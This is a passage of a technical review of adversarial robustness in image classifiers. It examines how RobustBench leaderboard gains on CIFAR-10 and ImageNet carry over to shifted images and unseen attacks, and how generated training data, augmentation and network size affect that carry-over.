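| Contrast | 0.39 | 0.92 | 14% | 24% | 0.63 |
| *All 15 corruptions* | 0.79 | 0.98 | 35% | 54% | 0.91 |

The average conversion rate for photographs from other sources is 0.64, but the rate falls as the new images become less like the training images. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 come from the same pool of web images as CIFAR-10, and more than four fifths of a gain carries over to them. The rate is 0.61 for CINIC-10, whose photographs come from ImageNet. It is 0.25 for CIFAR10-R, which Li and colleagues made from shrunken images of paintings, sculptures and other artistic renditions of eight of the ten classes.

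Robust accuracy on CIFAR10-R is low partly because networks misclassify many of its images even without an attack. According to the fitted line for clean accuracy, a network that recognises 93.68% of ordinary test images would recognise only about 37% of the artistic renditions, so its robust accuracy there can't be higher than that.

However, most of the gain in robust accuracy on new photographs comes from greater resistance to attack rather than better recognition. As leaderboard scores rose, clean accuracy on ordinary images increased from 87.03% to 93.68%, which corresponds to an increase from 61% to 67% on the four new sources. According to the fitted lines, the share of correctly recognised images from these sources that also withstand the attack rose from 41% to 61%. Had that share stayed at 41%, robust accuracy on the new sources would have risen by 2.6 points instead of 15.7.

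The fit also remains close among strong networks, unlike the fit for L2 attacks. Restricting the range of scores usually lowers R-squared, but for the new sources it is still 0.97 among public networks and 0.95 among networks whose clean and robust accuracy add up to at least 140. The same restrictions reduced R-squared for L2 attacks on ordinary images to 0.46 and 0.39. A developer choosing between two good networks can therefore rely on the leaderboard to pick the one that better withstands L-infinity attacks on new photographs.

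Networks trained for L2 robustness and attacked in L2 behave similarly, with a slope of 0.83 over all dataset shifts and an R-squared of 0.98. On ImageNet, the R-squared is nearly as high (0.96), but the slope is only 0.49. Fog is the worst ImageNet corruption, with ten points on the leaderboard test corresponding to about one point of robust accuracy in fog.

### Larger losses in stronger networks, and a collapse under noise

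Li and colleagues stress that networks with higher leaderboard scores lose more points on shifted images, which they describe as diminishing returns. For example, Wang's WideResNet-70-16 loses 26 points, compared with 18 for the weakest network in their main table, a fast-trained ResNet-18.

"Diminishing" is the wrong word for the returns, although the losses do grow, as they must on any line with a slope below one. Diminishing returns would make the line flatten towards the top of the ranking. For dataset shift as a whole, a straight line with a slope of 0.71 fits with an R-squared of 0.99, so there can be little flattening.

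Individual networks depart furthest from the fitted line under noise. A WideResNet-28-10 that Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with generated images has a robust accuracy of 60.9% on ordinary images. Under Gaussian noise, this falls to about 15%, while the fitted line predicts 46%. That is a loss of 46 points, compared with 9 for the average network. The network also loses 43 points under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, compared with an average of 12, and 38 points under shot noise, compared with an average of 8.

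This network drops from 22nd to 57th when Li and colleagues rank all the networks by the average of robust accuracy under dataset shift and under new attacks. The drop in rank exaggerates the difference in accuracy, because only 2.2 points separate the 27th network from the 57th. The network's poor results on three of the fifteen corruptions have a limited effect on its average. On all shifted images together, it has 35.1% robust accuracy, compared with 38.2% for another WideResNet-28-10 with nearly the same leaderboard score. A user whose camera produces noisy pictures could not tell from the average that this network is a poor choice.

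Nobody has identified the cause. RobustBench has three other networks trained by the same method, one of them also with generated images, and none collapses. Li and colleagues consistently found the same kind of collapse in networks trained with AutoAugment or IDBH, two schemes that vary the training images automatically. They suspect some image operation that those two schemes share and the other schemes they tested lack. All the collapses occurred in public networks, where R-squared for Gaussian noise is only 0.35. It is 0.86 in the whole pool because the researchers trained most of those networks themselves, and none of these collapsed.

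### Why noise and fog differ

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues offered an explanation for why results vary across corruptions. They found that adversarial training improves robustness to corruptions that mainly affect an image's high frequencies, which carry fine detail, but reduces robustness to those that affect its low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and gradients.

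A small calculation shows how this can happen. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 values, and a Fourier-type transform rewrites them as the strengths of 1,024 waves without changing the sum of the squares. If the values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the squared strengths add up to 1,024 × 0.0625 = 64. Natural images concentrate most of this total in a few broad waves. If ten broad waves hold 80% of it, an invented but reasonable split, each has a strength of about 2.26, and each of the other 1,014 waves has a strength of about 0.11.

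Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 0.1 to every wave, which obscures the fine waves but barely changes the broad ones. An L-infinity attacker at 8/255 can change this channel by a length of at most 1.0, which is nine times the strength of a fine wave but less than half that of a broad one. A network attacked during training therefore learns to ignore fine detail and rely on the broad waves, which also protects it from noise. Halving the contrast, however, reduces every broad wave by 1.13, and a network that depends on those waves has no other information to use.

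Frequency alone can't be the whole explanation, because brightness has the lowest frequency of all. Brightening a picture adds the same amount to every value, apart from values that reach the maximum, and yet leaderboard gains carry over to brightened images at a rate of 0.98. Fog and contrast have something else in common: both shrink the differences between the parts of a picture. For robust accuracy this matters in a purely arithmetical way. Let $m$ be the grey level towards which the picture fades, and $c$ the fraction of contrast that remains. An attack δ on the faded picture is then

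$$m + c\,(x-m) + \delta \;=\; m + c\,\Big(x + \frac{\delta}{c} - m\Big),$$

which is the same as attacking the original picture with δ/c and fading it afterwards. At half contrast, a budget of 8/255 has the effect of 16/255 on the original. Even a network that recognised faded pictures perfectly would lose robust accuracy, since the attacker's budget stays fixed while the evidence in the picture shrinks. The low slopes for fog and contrast in the table probably combine both effects. Clean accuracy suffers too: the fitted line gives a network with 93.68% clean accuracy only 54% on low-contrast images, without any attack.

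The choice of corruptions in a benchmark therefore affects how good adversarial training looks. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, examined the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, the same types as in CIFAR-10-C. For each pair of corruptions, they compared three networks of one design, of which the first had trained on images with corruption 1, the second on images with corruption 2 and the third on clean images only. Write $R_j^{(i)}$ for the accuracy of network $i$ on corruption $j$, as a fraction of its clean accuracy, with $i=0$ for the network trained on clean images. The overlap between the two corruptions is

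$$O = \max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_2^{(1)}-R_2^{(0)}}{R_2^{(2)}-R_2^{(0)}}+\frac{R_1^{(2)}-R_1^{(0)}}{R_1^{(1)}-R_1^{(0)}}\right)\right\}.$$

The overlap score for two corruptions is 1 if training on one helps with the other as much as training on the other directly, and 0 if it doesn't help at all. The three kinds of noise, the four kinds of blur and pixelation overlapped most, with similar results for two network designs. These eight of the fifteen corruptions all damage fine texture, so an unweighted average counts resistance to lost texture several times and resistance to fog or low contrast only once or twice.

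Laugros and colleagues then looked at four published networks designed for corruption robustness. All four improved more on the eight overlapping corruptions than on the other seven. One improved by 21 points of a standardised error score on the eight and by 5 on the seven. Three of the four did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 when a uniform border or square covered part of the picture, which no ImageNet-C corruption resembles. These results don't directly concern leaderboard networks, but they do mean that a slope of 0.79 for "corruptions" depends on which fifteen the benchmark's designers picked. A set with more fog and less blur would give a lower slope.

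### How much of the gain in recognition is ordinary clean accuracy

For clean accuracy, RobustBench's positive correlation and the R-squared of 0.18 in the larger study seem to conflict, but each is probably correct for its own set of networks. Among the 20 well-known L-infinity networks that Li and colleagues list in their main table, the leaderboard score accounts for 77% of the variation in clean accuracy on shifted images. In published work, the same improvements, chiefly more data and larger networks, have raised both clean and robust accuracy. The networks trained for the larger study include TRADES versions with different balances between clean and robust accuracy. Changing that balance raises one and lowers the other, which weakens the correlation.

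A regression across the 20 networks that predicts clean accuracy on shifted images from clean and robust accuracy on ordinary images gives a coefficient of 1.28 for clean accuracy and −0.06 for robust accuracy. If two networks have equal clean accuracy on ordinary images, the one with ten more points of robust accuracy is therefore predicted to score about 0.6 points lower on shifted images. Twenty networks are too few to establish that the effect is negative, but they rule out a large positive one.

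Comparing individual models also shows that a more robust model can do worse on shifted images. A WideResNet-28-10 by Xu and colleagues has 93.6% clean accuracy and 64.7% robust accuracy, and it recognises 77.2% of shifted images. Wang's WideResNet-70-16 has slightly lower clean accuracy, 93.2%, and its robust accuracy is six points higher, but it recognises only 76.0% of shifted images.

The first gain in accuracy on corrupted images, from an undefended network to any adversarially trained one, seems to come from robustness, and later gains from better recognition in general. The undefended WideResNet-28-10 in RobustBench's corruption ranking scores 73.46%. The fitted line predicts a higher score on the 15 corruptions, about 78%, for a network with the clean accuracy of the plain ResNet-50 from 2019, even though the adversarially trained networks in RobustBench's collection are noticeably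 less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. For the 2024 leader's clean accuracy, the line predicts about 85%.

Adversarial training also makes accuracy in noise easier to predict from clean accuracy. The two are almost uncorrelated among ordinary networks under Gaussian or shot noise, but R-squared is around 0.8 or higher among adversarially trained ones. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the severe damage that corruptions do to ordinary networks, which varies greatly between networks.

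If the benefit comes from adversarial training itself rather than from a high score at 8/255, training with a smaller budget might work better against corruptions. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Common Corruptions* (2022) that adversarial training is a strong defence against corruptions if developers choose the budget for that purpose. In Hou and Liu's experiment with a ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell from 93.09% to 84.07% as the training budget grew from 1/255 to 8/255. The line fitted by Li and colleagues has a slope of 0.93 points of corruption accuracy per point of clean accuracy, so this nine-point drop would lower accuracy on corrupted images by about eight points, unless the extra robustness made up for it. The estimate is rough because they fitted the line only to networks trained at 8/255.

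The training norm also matters. Croce and colleagues noted that L2 networks did particularly well on CIFAR-10-C. In the larger study, an L2 network by Gowal and colleagues with 90.9% clean accuracy correctly classifies 74.7% of shifted images, while an L-infinity network by the same group with 91.1% clean accuracy correctly classifies 73.2%. This 1.5-point gap, at almost equal clean accuracy, is larger than any gain from leaderboard progress alone.

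### A network that has one skill without the other

CARD-Deck, a combination of small compressed networks, leads RobustBench's corruption ranking. The table compares it with the top L-infinity network in the study by Li and colleagues to show how much the two outcomes can differ.

| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary images | Clean accuracy, shifted images | Robust accuracy, ordinary images | Robust accuracy, shifted images |
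|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.6% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Wang, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |

CARD-Deck's accuracy on the shifted images is 7.5 points higher, although it has practically no resistance to attack. Part of that lead comes from its clean accuracy, which is 3.4 points higher. With the fitted slope of 0.94 for clean accuracy, that difference accounts for 3.2 points on the shifted images. The other 4.3 points are a real advantage under shift, which CARD-Deck achieves without adversarial training.

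CARD-Deck is the better choice for an application that faces bad weather but no attackers, although a ranking by L-infinity robustness would put it near the bottom. A single network can have some robustness to both image shifts and attacks. Wang's L2 network, for example, recognises 80.0% of shifted images and withstands L2 attacks on 60.8% of them.

### Natural shifts on ImageNet

The idea of subtracting what clean accuracy already predicts comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which tested 204 networks in 213 conditions on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs. The paper separates synthetic shifts, which alter existing images, from natural ones, which use unaltered photographs. ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure, is a natural shift.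 Humans are about equally accurate on both versions, so a drop in accuracy on the new one is due to a weakness in the networks.

Taori and colleagues fitted a line to 78 ordinary networks and measured every other network's effective robustness against it. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness to synthetic attacks bounded in L-infinity or L2, and 0.24 with effective robustness to synthetic image corruptions. Almost no method designed for robustness helped on new photographs beyond its effect on ordinary accuracy. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied data, but it helped only in some cases. One network trained on about a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points, while another trained on 300 million images lost 0.2.

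The result is consistent with the close fit on CIFAR-10.1 because the two studies measured different things. Taori and colleagues measured recognition of new photographs without an attacker, and their correlation concerns only the differences in accuracy that clean accuracy does not explain. On CIFAR-10, too, clean accuracy leaves almost none of these differences unexplained. Li and colleagues attacked the new photographs to get their R-squared of 0.99.

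On video, adversarially trained networks were steadier from frame to frame but still wrong more often than networks of the same design trained without it. Taori and colleagues took short runs of neighbouring frames that look alike to people and scored each network on the frame it handled worst. Networks trained against norm-bounded attacks lay 6.7 points above the line on one video set and 4.9 on the other, which makes sense because small differences between frames resemble small perturbations. But the line predicts this score from accuracy on the central frame, which adversarial training lowers. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored on average 8.5 points lower than standard ones on the first set and 0.7 points lower on the second.

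Robust models also had one clear success on new images. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects, an adversarially trained network with an added denoising step scored 5.7 points higher than its counterpart without adversarial training. Paintings and sculptures keep an object's shape but lose its usual texture, so a network that relies on broad shapes could well have an advantage there. The gain is in clean accuracy, so it doesn't contradict the poor conversion rate for attacks on CIFAR10-R.

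The results for the 56 newer ImageNet networks that Li and colleagues tested don't show whether robustness itself improves accuracy on shifted images, because the more robust networks are also the more accurate ones on ordinary images. Their leaderboard score accounts for 89% of the variation in clean accuracy on shifted images, far more than on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy on ordinary images accounts for 92%. The best network, a Swin-L, recognises 78.9% of ordinary images and 45.8% of shifted ones. Under attack, these figures fall to 59.8% and 23.6%.

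### What a perfect leaderboard score would bring

Li and colleagues extend their fitted lines to a hypothetical network with a leaderboard score of 100% and call the value there the upper limit of existing methods. For CIFAR-10 networks trained for L-infinity, this limit is 66% robust accuracy under dataset shift and 52% under new attacks. It is 71% and 35% for L2 networks, and 43% and 52% for ImageNet networks. They conclude that better leaderboard scores alone are unlikely to produce networks that are reliable in practice.

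The conclusion is reasonable, but the extrapolated figures are less reliable than the fits behind them. The strongest network in the L-infinity fit scores 70.7%, so the line extends almost thirty points beyond the data. The highest scores on it may also be meaningless, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would reach only about 90% at this budget because some attacked images no longer show their original class. Fairer forecasts of the upper limit come from reading the lines at 90.46%, which gives lower figures of 59% for dataset shift and about 47% for new attacks.

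The average for new attacks also includes an impossible value, because the line for the recolouring attack reaches 117% at a perfect leaderboard score. Capping that value at 100% lowers the average of the six lines to about 48%.

Under dataset shift, only part of the gap between 66% and 100% is lost robustness. The line for clean accuracy predicts only 82% accuracy on shifted images for a network that recognises every ordinary test image, so about 18 of the missing 34 points would be lost even without an attack. People may also fail to recognise some of those images, since CIFAR-10-C includes severely damaged pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Without a human score on the shifted images, nobody knows how far 66% is below the attainable level.

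"Upper limit" is a misleading name because a fitted line passes through the middle of a group of networks, and half of them can lie above it. The line gives the typical result to expect from continuing with the same mixture of methods. Under dataset shift, the methods that Li and colleagues examined lie within about two points of the line, so none of them did much better than expected.

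## Comparisons that change the training data

A line fitted across many networks can't show the effect of any single improvement. Changes in training data account for much of the rise in leaderboard scores, and researchers can test them while keeping the network design fixed. In the most useful comparison of this kind, training on a large set of generated images raised robust accuracy by 9.0 points on the leaderboard test, 6.9 points on shifted images and 4.3 points under new attacks. These gains are almost exactly what the fitted lines predict. Later leaderboard gains from better image generators seem to have carried over less well to shifted images.

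### How generated images enter adversarial training

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, describe a way to add training images without using outside photographs. The developer first uses CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to train an ordinary classifier and a generative model, which produces new images resembling the ones it was trained on. The generative model then produces a million or more images, and the classifier labels them. Finally, the developer adversarially trains the robust network on a mixture of real and generated images.

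If α is the share of real images in the mixture and $g$ is the ordinary classifier, the training problem becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), g(x))\Big].$$

Both terms use the same norm and budget. An L-infinity network trained this way is trained on more pictures of cats and trucks, but never on warps, colour shifts or L2 attacks. Any carry-over to those threats must come from learning the classes better or from resisting L-infinity attacks better.

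With α = 0.3, a common choice, each pass over 50,000 images contains 15,000 real and 35,000 generated ones, so a pass takes the same compute however many generated images exist. The labels on the generated images need not be perfect. Gowal and colleagues normally assigned them with a classifier that had 95.68% accuracy, but even with one at 74.47%, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 59.83% robust accuracy, compared with 57.14% without generated images.

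### Why more images help

Adversarial training overfits badly. Late in training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) show that this drop begins soon after the training steps are made smaller, two thirds of the way through training. Adding 500,000 outside photographs eliminated this drop, as did adding a million images from a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

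Repetition may explain this. Over 200 passes, a network that uses only CIFAR-10 trains on each photograph 200 times and can memorise it along with the attacks on it. The best network that Gowal and colleagues trained made 2,000 passes of 50,000 images each. It drew at most 100 million times from a pool of 100 million generated images, so it trained on a typical one about once.

The new images also have to differ from the original training images. Gowal and colleagues took samples from several sources and checked whether each was closest to a training image, a test image or another sample. Samples from an ideal source would be split evenly among the three. Of the samples made by blending two training images, 90% were closest to a training image and only 4% to a test image. Of the diffusion images, 29% were closest to a training image and 29% to a test image.

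How much generated images help depends greatly on the generator. A WideResNet-28-10 trained without generated images had 54.44% robust accuracy. Adding a million images from BigGAN, an older type of generator, raised this to 55.99%, while adding a million diffusion images instead raised it to 60.73%. Even very blurry random images, drawn from a normal distribution fitted to each class, raised it to 55.37%.

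Robustness on images from one source can be almost entirely lost on images from another source, even when the ten classes are the same. When Gowal and colleagues trained a network on BigGAN images alone, its robust accuracy was about 52 points lower on CIFAR-10 photographs than on unseen BigGAN images. When they trained on diffusion images instead, the gap was about 6 points.

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, prove a limit on how large such a failure can be. Let $\mathrm{Rob}(h, D)$ be the average distance from an image in source $D$ to the nearest input that the classifier $h$ gets wrong. For two sources with the same class frequencies,

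$$|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D) - \mathrm{Rob}(h,D)| \le W(D,\tilde D),$$

where $W$ is the average distance one would have to move the images of each class in one source to turn them into those of the other, matched as cheaply as possible. The reason is simple. If one image lies 0.01 from another, and the second lies 0.03 from its nearest error, then the first lies at most 0.04 from an error.

The theorem also holds for photographs from another collection, but it probably guarantees nothing useful about them, because two photographs of cats usually differ by far more than 8/255 in some colour values. Carry-over to new photographs therefore still has to be measured.

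### The scores in L-infinity and L2

The table lists results for one network design, the WideResNet-70-16, with successive training sets. "Older" and "newer" refer to diffusion models from 2020 and 2022, and CutMix pastes part of one training image onto another.

| Training images | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 57.14% | 74.50% |
| CIFAR-10 with CutMix | 60.07% | 76.66% |
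| 1 million generated, older model | 63.58% | 78.31% |
| The same with CutMix | 64.20% | 80.38% |
| 100 million generated, older model | 66.10% | not reported |
| 1 million generated, newer model | 65.54% | 81.16% |
| 50 million generated, newer model | 70.69% | 84.86% |

The two rows for the newer model come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023). They replaced the generator and kept the training procedure almost unchanged. The new generator can produce images of a requested class, so the images need no separate labels. Sehwag's team reported similar gains for smaller networks, up to 7.5 points in L-infinity and 6.7 in L2.

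When Wang and colleagues went from 1 million to 50 million images, they also trained for five times as many passes. In addition, they used a classifier to select the 1 million images as the best fifth of 5 million, but left the larger set unselected. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), which reuses Wang's images to train networks with provable robustness, avoids this difference in selection by drawing its smaller set at random.

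The higher scores that Bartoldson and colleagues and Wu and colleagues have reached since then also rely on generated images.

From the first row to the last, the L2 score rises by 0.76 points for each L-infinity point, and Wang's retrained network leads RobustBench's L2 ranking. But as in RobustBench's rankings, each row's two scores come from separately trained networks, so they don't show how far one network's gains carry over. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, an L-infinity network by Wang's team scored about 14 points lower under L2 attacks than the network retrained for those attacks.

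The main comparisons by Gowal, Rebuffi and Wang's teams can't fill this gap, because they attack each network only in the norm and at the budget used to train it. Rebuffi and colleagues varied the L-infinity budget from 0 to 64/255 on three networks, but they did so to check that their attacks worked properly. Robust accuracy fell gradually, as it should when attacks work.

The method also helps less when there are already many real images. On ImageNet, 5 million generated images raised a ResNet-152's robust accuracy at 4/255 from 44.44% to 45.30%, and a ResNet-50 hardly improved.

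### One design, three training sets

Li and colleagues ran the missing tests on three L-infinity networks, all WideResNet-70-16 models from the group that developed the method. One was trained on CIFAR-10 alone, one on CIFAR-10 plus the 100 million generated images, and one on CIFAR-10 plus photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. The leaderboard scores differ slightly from those above because Li and colleagues used a faster attack.

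| Measure | CIFAR-10 only | Generated images added | Real photographs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary images | 85.29% | 88.74% | 91.10% |
| Clean accuracy, shifted images | 66.98% | 70.68% | 73.24% |
| Robust accuracy, ordinary images | 57.24% | 66.24% | 66.03% |
| Robust accuracy, shifted images | 35.90% | 42.76% | 42.58% |
| Robust accuracy, six new attacks | 29.39% | 33.65% | 34.00% |

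Training with generated images raises the score by 9.00 points on the leaderboard test, 6.86 points on shifted images and 4.26 points under the six new attacks. Dividing the last two gains by the leaderboard gain gives conversion rates of 0.76 for shifted images and 0.47 for the new attacks. When the training images are real photographs, the rates are 0.76 and 0.52.

Clean accuracy rises by 3.45 points on ordinary images and 3.70 on shifted ones, so better recognition accounts for some of the gain under attack, but less than half. The network withstands the attack on 54% of the shifted images it classifies correctly when trained without generated images, and on 60% when trained with them. If that share had stayed at 54%, robust accuracy on shifted images would have risen by about 2.0 points instead of 6.9.

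The gains follow the lines fitted across all the L-infinity networks, which have slopes of 0.71 for shifted images and 0.47 for new attacks. Adversarial effective robustness, the distance above or below the line, rises by 0.44 points for shifted images and 0.05 for new attacks. Changes this small may be due to chance, because the leaderboard score alone varied by about 0.4 points when Gowal and colleagues trained ten WideResNet-28-10s with identical settings.

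Li and colleagues describe this result in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In their introduction they list extra data among techniques with "limited or no benefit", but in their section on data they write that it "boosts both robustness and adversarial effective robustness". The introduction makes sense only as a statement about effective robustness. Extra data improves robustness to attacks on foggy or unfamiliar photographs by almost seven points, which is a large benefit, but practically none of that gain is beyond what the trend predicts.

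The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the training details that Wang and colleagues list show 200 passes for the network without extra data and 2,000 for the one with generated images. Longer training alone doesn't explain the leaderboard gain. Rebuffi and colleagues doubled the baseline's training to 400 passes and got 57.17%, no real improvement, while Wang's network with a million generated images reached 65.54% after 400 passes with the same batch size. The conversion rates therefore reflect the combined effect of more images and the longer training that more images make worthwhile.

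Real photographs help far more per image than generated ones. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 65.88% with 500,000 photographs, about what the older diffusion model achieved with 100 million generated images. Photographs also improve recognition more, by 5.81 points on ordinary images and 6.26 on shifted ones. Some of the advantage on shifted images could arise because the added photographs come from 80 Million Tiny Images, as do two of the four new photograph collections, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. Even so, both kinds of data give the same robust accuracy on shifted images.

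### What a better generator added

Wang's L-infinity network has the same design as these three, and it trained for as many passes as the one that used 100 million images from an older generator. Comparing the two shows roughly what the newer generator contributed. The leaderboard score rises by 4.5 points, from 66.2% to 70.7%, and accuracy under the six new attacks rises by 2.2 points, close to the usual rate. But robust accuracy on shifted images rises by only 1.6 points, from 42.8% to 44.4%, a conversion rate below 0.4 and about half of what the fitted line predicts.

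Over the same step, accuracy without an attack rose by 4.5 points on ordinary images and 5.3 points on shifted ones. But among shifted images classified correctly without an attack, the share still classified correctly under attack fell from 60% to 58%. One plausible reason is that the newly correct images are difficult ones that lie close to the decision boundary and are easy to attack. Even on the leaderboard test, better accuracy without an attack accounts for about three quarters of the gain in accuracy under attack.

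A comparison with equal numbers of images, equal batch sizes and 400 passes each points the same way. Wang and colleagues list a WideResNet-70-16 that Pang's team trained in 2022 on a million images from the older generator, with 88.57% clean and 63.74% robust accuracy. Their own network with a million newer images has 91.98% and 65.54%. Clean accuracy is 3.4 points higher, but the share of recognised images that withstand attack is 71% rather than 72%. (Pang's team also used a different training loss.)

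These are single networks, so the low rate of 0.4 could be partly due to chance. A smaller architecture, WideResNet-28-10, shows the same effect less strongly. From the Rebuffi team's network to the Wang team's, the leaderboard score rises by 6.4 points and robust accuracy on shifted images by 3.8, a rate of 0.59. If the pattern holds, the most recent leaderboard gains have improved accuracy on shifted images more than the robustness scores suggest when there is no attacker, and less when there is one.

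### Extra data in networks trained for L2

Li and colleagues also tested WideResNet-70-16s trained against L2 attacks. For these models, the six new attacks include L-infinity at 8/255 and L2 with a larger budget of 1.

| L2 network | Extra images | L2, ordinary images | L2, shifted images | Six new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal, 2020 | None | 74.51% | 52.20% | 25.76% |
| Gowal, 2020 | Real | 80.56% | 56.18% | 30.48% |
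| Rebuffi, 2021 | Real | 82.36% | 57.94% | 31.71% |
| Rebuffi, 2021 | Generated | 80.42% | 56.82% | 34.58% |
| Wang, 2023 | Generated | 84.97% | 60.83% | 36.65% |

These scores measure how a single network performs against threats it didn't train on, unlike the retraining results. From the first row to the last, the L2 score rises by 10.5 points, the score on shifted images by 8.6 and the average under new attacks by 10.9. The average under new attacks therefore rises by about one point for each point of L2 score, twice the rate for L-infinity networks. Wang's L2 network already exceeds the 35% that Li and colleagues' line predicts for a perfect L2 score, so the line badly underestimates the gains from generated data for this group of networks.

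Li and colleagues write that real photographs improve effective robustness under new attacks more than generated images do. The L-infinity comparison favors real photographs, but only by half a point. Rebuffi's two L2 networks show the opposite. The one trained with generated images scores 2.9 points higher under new attacks, although its L2 score is 1.9 points lower. There is no good evidence that either kind of image is generally better for resisting unfamiliar attacks.

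### Altering the training images

Developers can also augment their data by varying the images they already have. Random flips and crops have long been standard, but until 2021 stronger augmentation seemed not to help adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues found that it does help if the final network's parameters are a running average of their values during training. With this averaging, CutMix raised the L-infinity robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 54.44% to 57.50%. Adding CutMix to training with generated images did not improve that network, but it improved the larger WideResNet-70-16 by 0.6 points.

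Li and colleagues compared augmentations on two model designs, a WideResNet-34-10 and a vision transformer (ViT-B), both trained without extra data. Cutout blanks out a square of the image. TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen operation, such as a rotation or a colour change. AutoAugment and IDBH combine several operations. Each cell gives robust accuracy on ordinary images, on shifted images and under the six new attacks, in that order.

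| Augmentation | WideResNet-34-10 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 52.4 / 31.6 / 26.5 | 47.0 / 28.9 / 27.4 |
| Cutout | 53.3 / 31.0 / 27.0 | 49.6 / 30.7 / 29.7 |
| CutMix | 53.9 / 31.7 / 28.5 | 47.5 / 29.9 / 30.5 |
| TrivialAugment | 54.2 / 32.9 / 28.6 | 46.6 / 29.6 / 30.4 |
| AutoAugment | 55.1 / 32.2 / 29.1 | 48.1 / 29.8 / 30.9 |
| IDBH | 55.6 / 33.0 / 28.6 | 51.6 / 32.1 / 30.6 |

Under new attacks, every augmentation beats random crops on both designs, by at least 2 points in every case except Cutout on the WideResNet. Most of these gains are larger than the leaderboard gain predicts. The clearest case is TrivialAugment on the transformer, which lowers the leaderboard score by 0.4 points. A developer who looked only at the ranking would discard it, but it raises accuracy by 3.0 points under new attacks and by 0.7 points on shifted images.

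The WideResNet's gains on shifted images are mostly disappointing. AutoAugment adds 2.7 points on the leaderboard test but only 0.6 on shifted images, probably in part because networks trained with AutoAugment or IDBH lose much of their robustness under noise. TrivialAugment has the best rate of the five, gaining 0.79 points on shifted images for each point on the leaderboard test. Results also depend on the settings. Rebuffi and colleagues found that AutoAugment reduced L-infinity robustness in their own experiments, which they attribute to its having been tuned for ordinary classifiers.

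### More data without adversarial training

If extra images help because they teach a network the classes better, they might also help without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 ImageNet models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their "attacks" include random changes to hue, saturation, contrast and brightness, overlaid geometric patterns, inserted objects, common corruptions and artistic renditions, but don't search for a model's weaknesses.

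The team measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. Better clean accuracy therefore doesn't automatically improve the result. With $n$ training images, the fitted success rate in percent is

$$55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} n,$$

so ten times as much data goes with a rate 3.16 points lower. But models with more training data also tend to be larger (the correlation is 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted data and model size together, the benefit of ten times more data shrank to 0.46 points. Over the whole range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, that makes about 2 points instead of 13.5.

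The kind of data seems to matter more than the amount. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had a success rate of 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but didn't beat it.

These results aren't directly comparable to the nine-point gain on CIFAR-10, because none of the attacks uses a model's gradients and the models differ in many ways besides their training data. They do suggest that more training data alone adds little general robustness. Zimmerli and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50s on images overlaid with geometric patterns. This made the networks robust to patterns of other shapes, sizes and orientations, but not to patterns in colours absent from the training images.

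## Comparisons that change the network

Developers near the top of the leaderboard have enlarged both their networks and their training sets. When only the network grows, L-infinity models for CIFAR-10 gain robustness on shifted images at the usual rate but gain almost none against new attacks. Some design changes, by contrast, barely affect the score in the training norm but raise robustness in other norms by about ten points.

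### Larger networks with similar training

Li and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families of L-infinity networks. Rebuffi's team trained the WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with generated images. The other two families, ordinary ResNets and ConvNeXts (a newer convolutional design), are for ImageNet. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained the ConvNeXts for *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. The last three columns give robust accuracy.

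| Network | Parameters | Ordinary images | Shifted images | Six new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 60.88% | 38.54% | 33.63% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.33% | 41.01% | 34.12% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 415 million | 64.82% | 41.43% | 33.90% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 32.02% | 9.23% | 13.71% |
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 39.76% | 12.44% | 16.82% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 43.62% | 14.13% | 17.23% |
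| ConvNeXt-S | 50 million | 52.66% | 19.35% | 26.87% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 56.24% | 21.77% | 27.89% |
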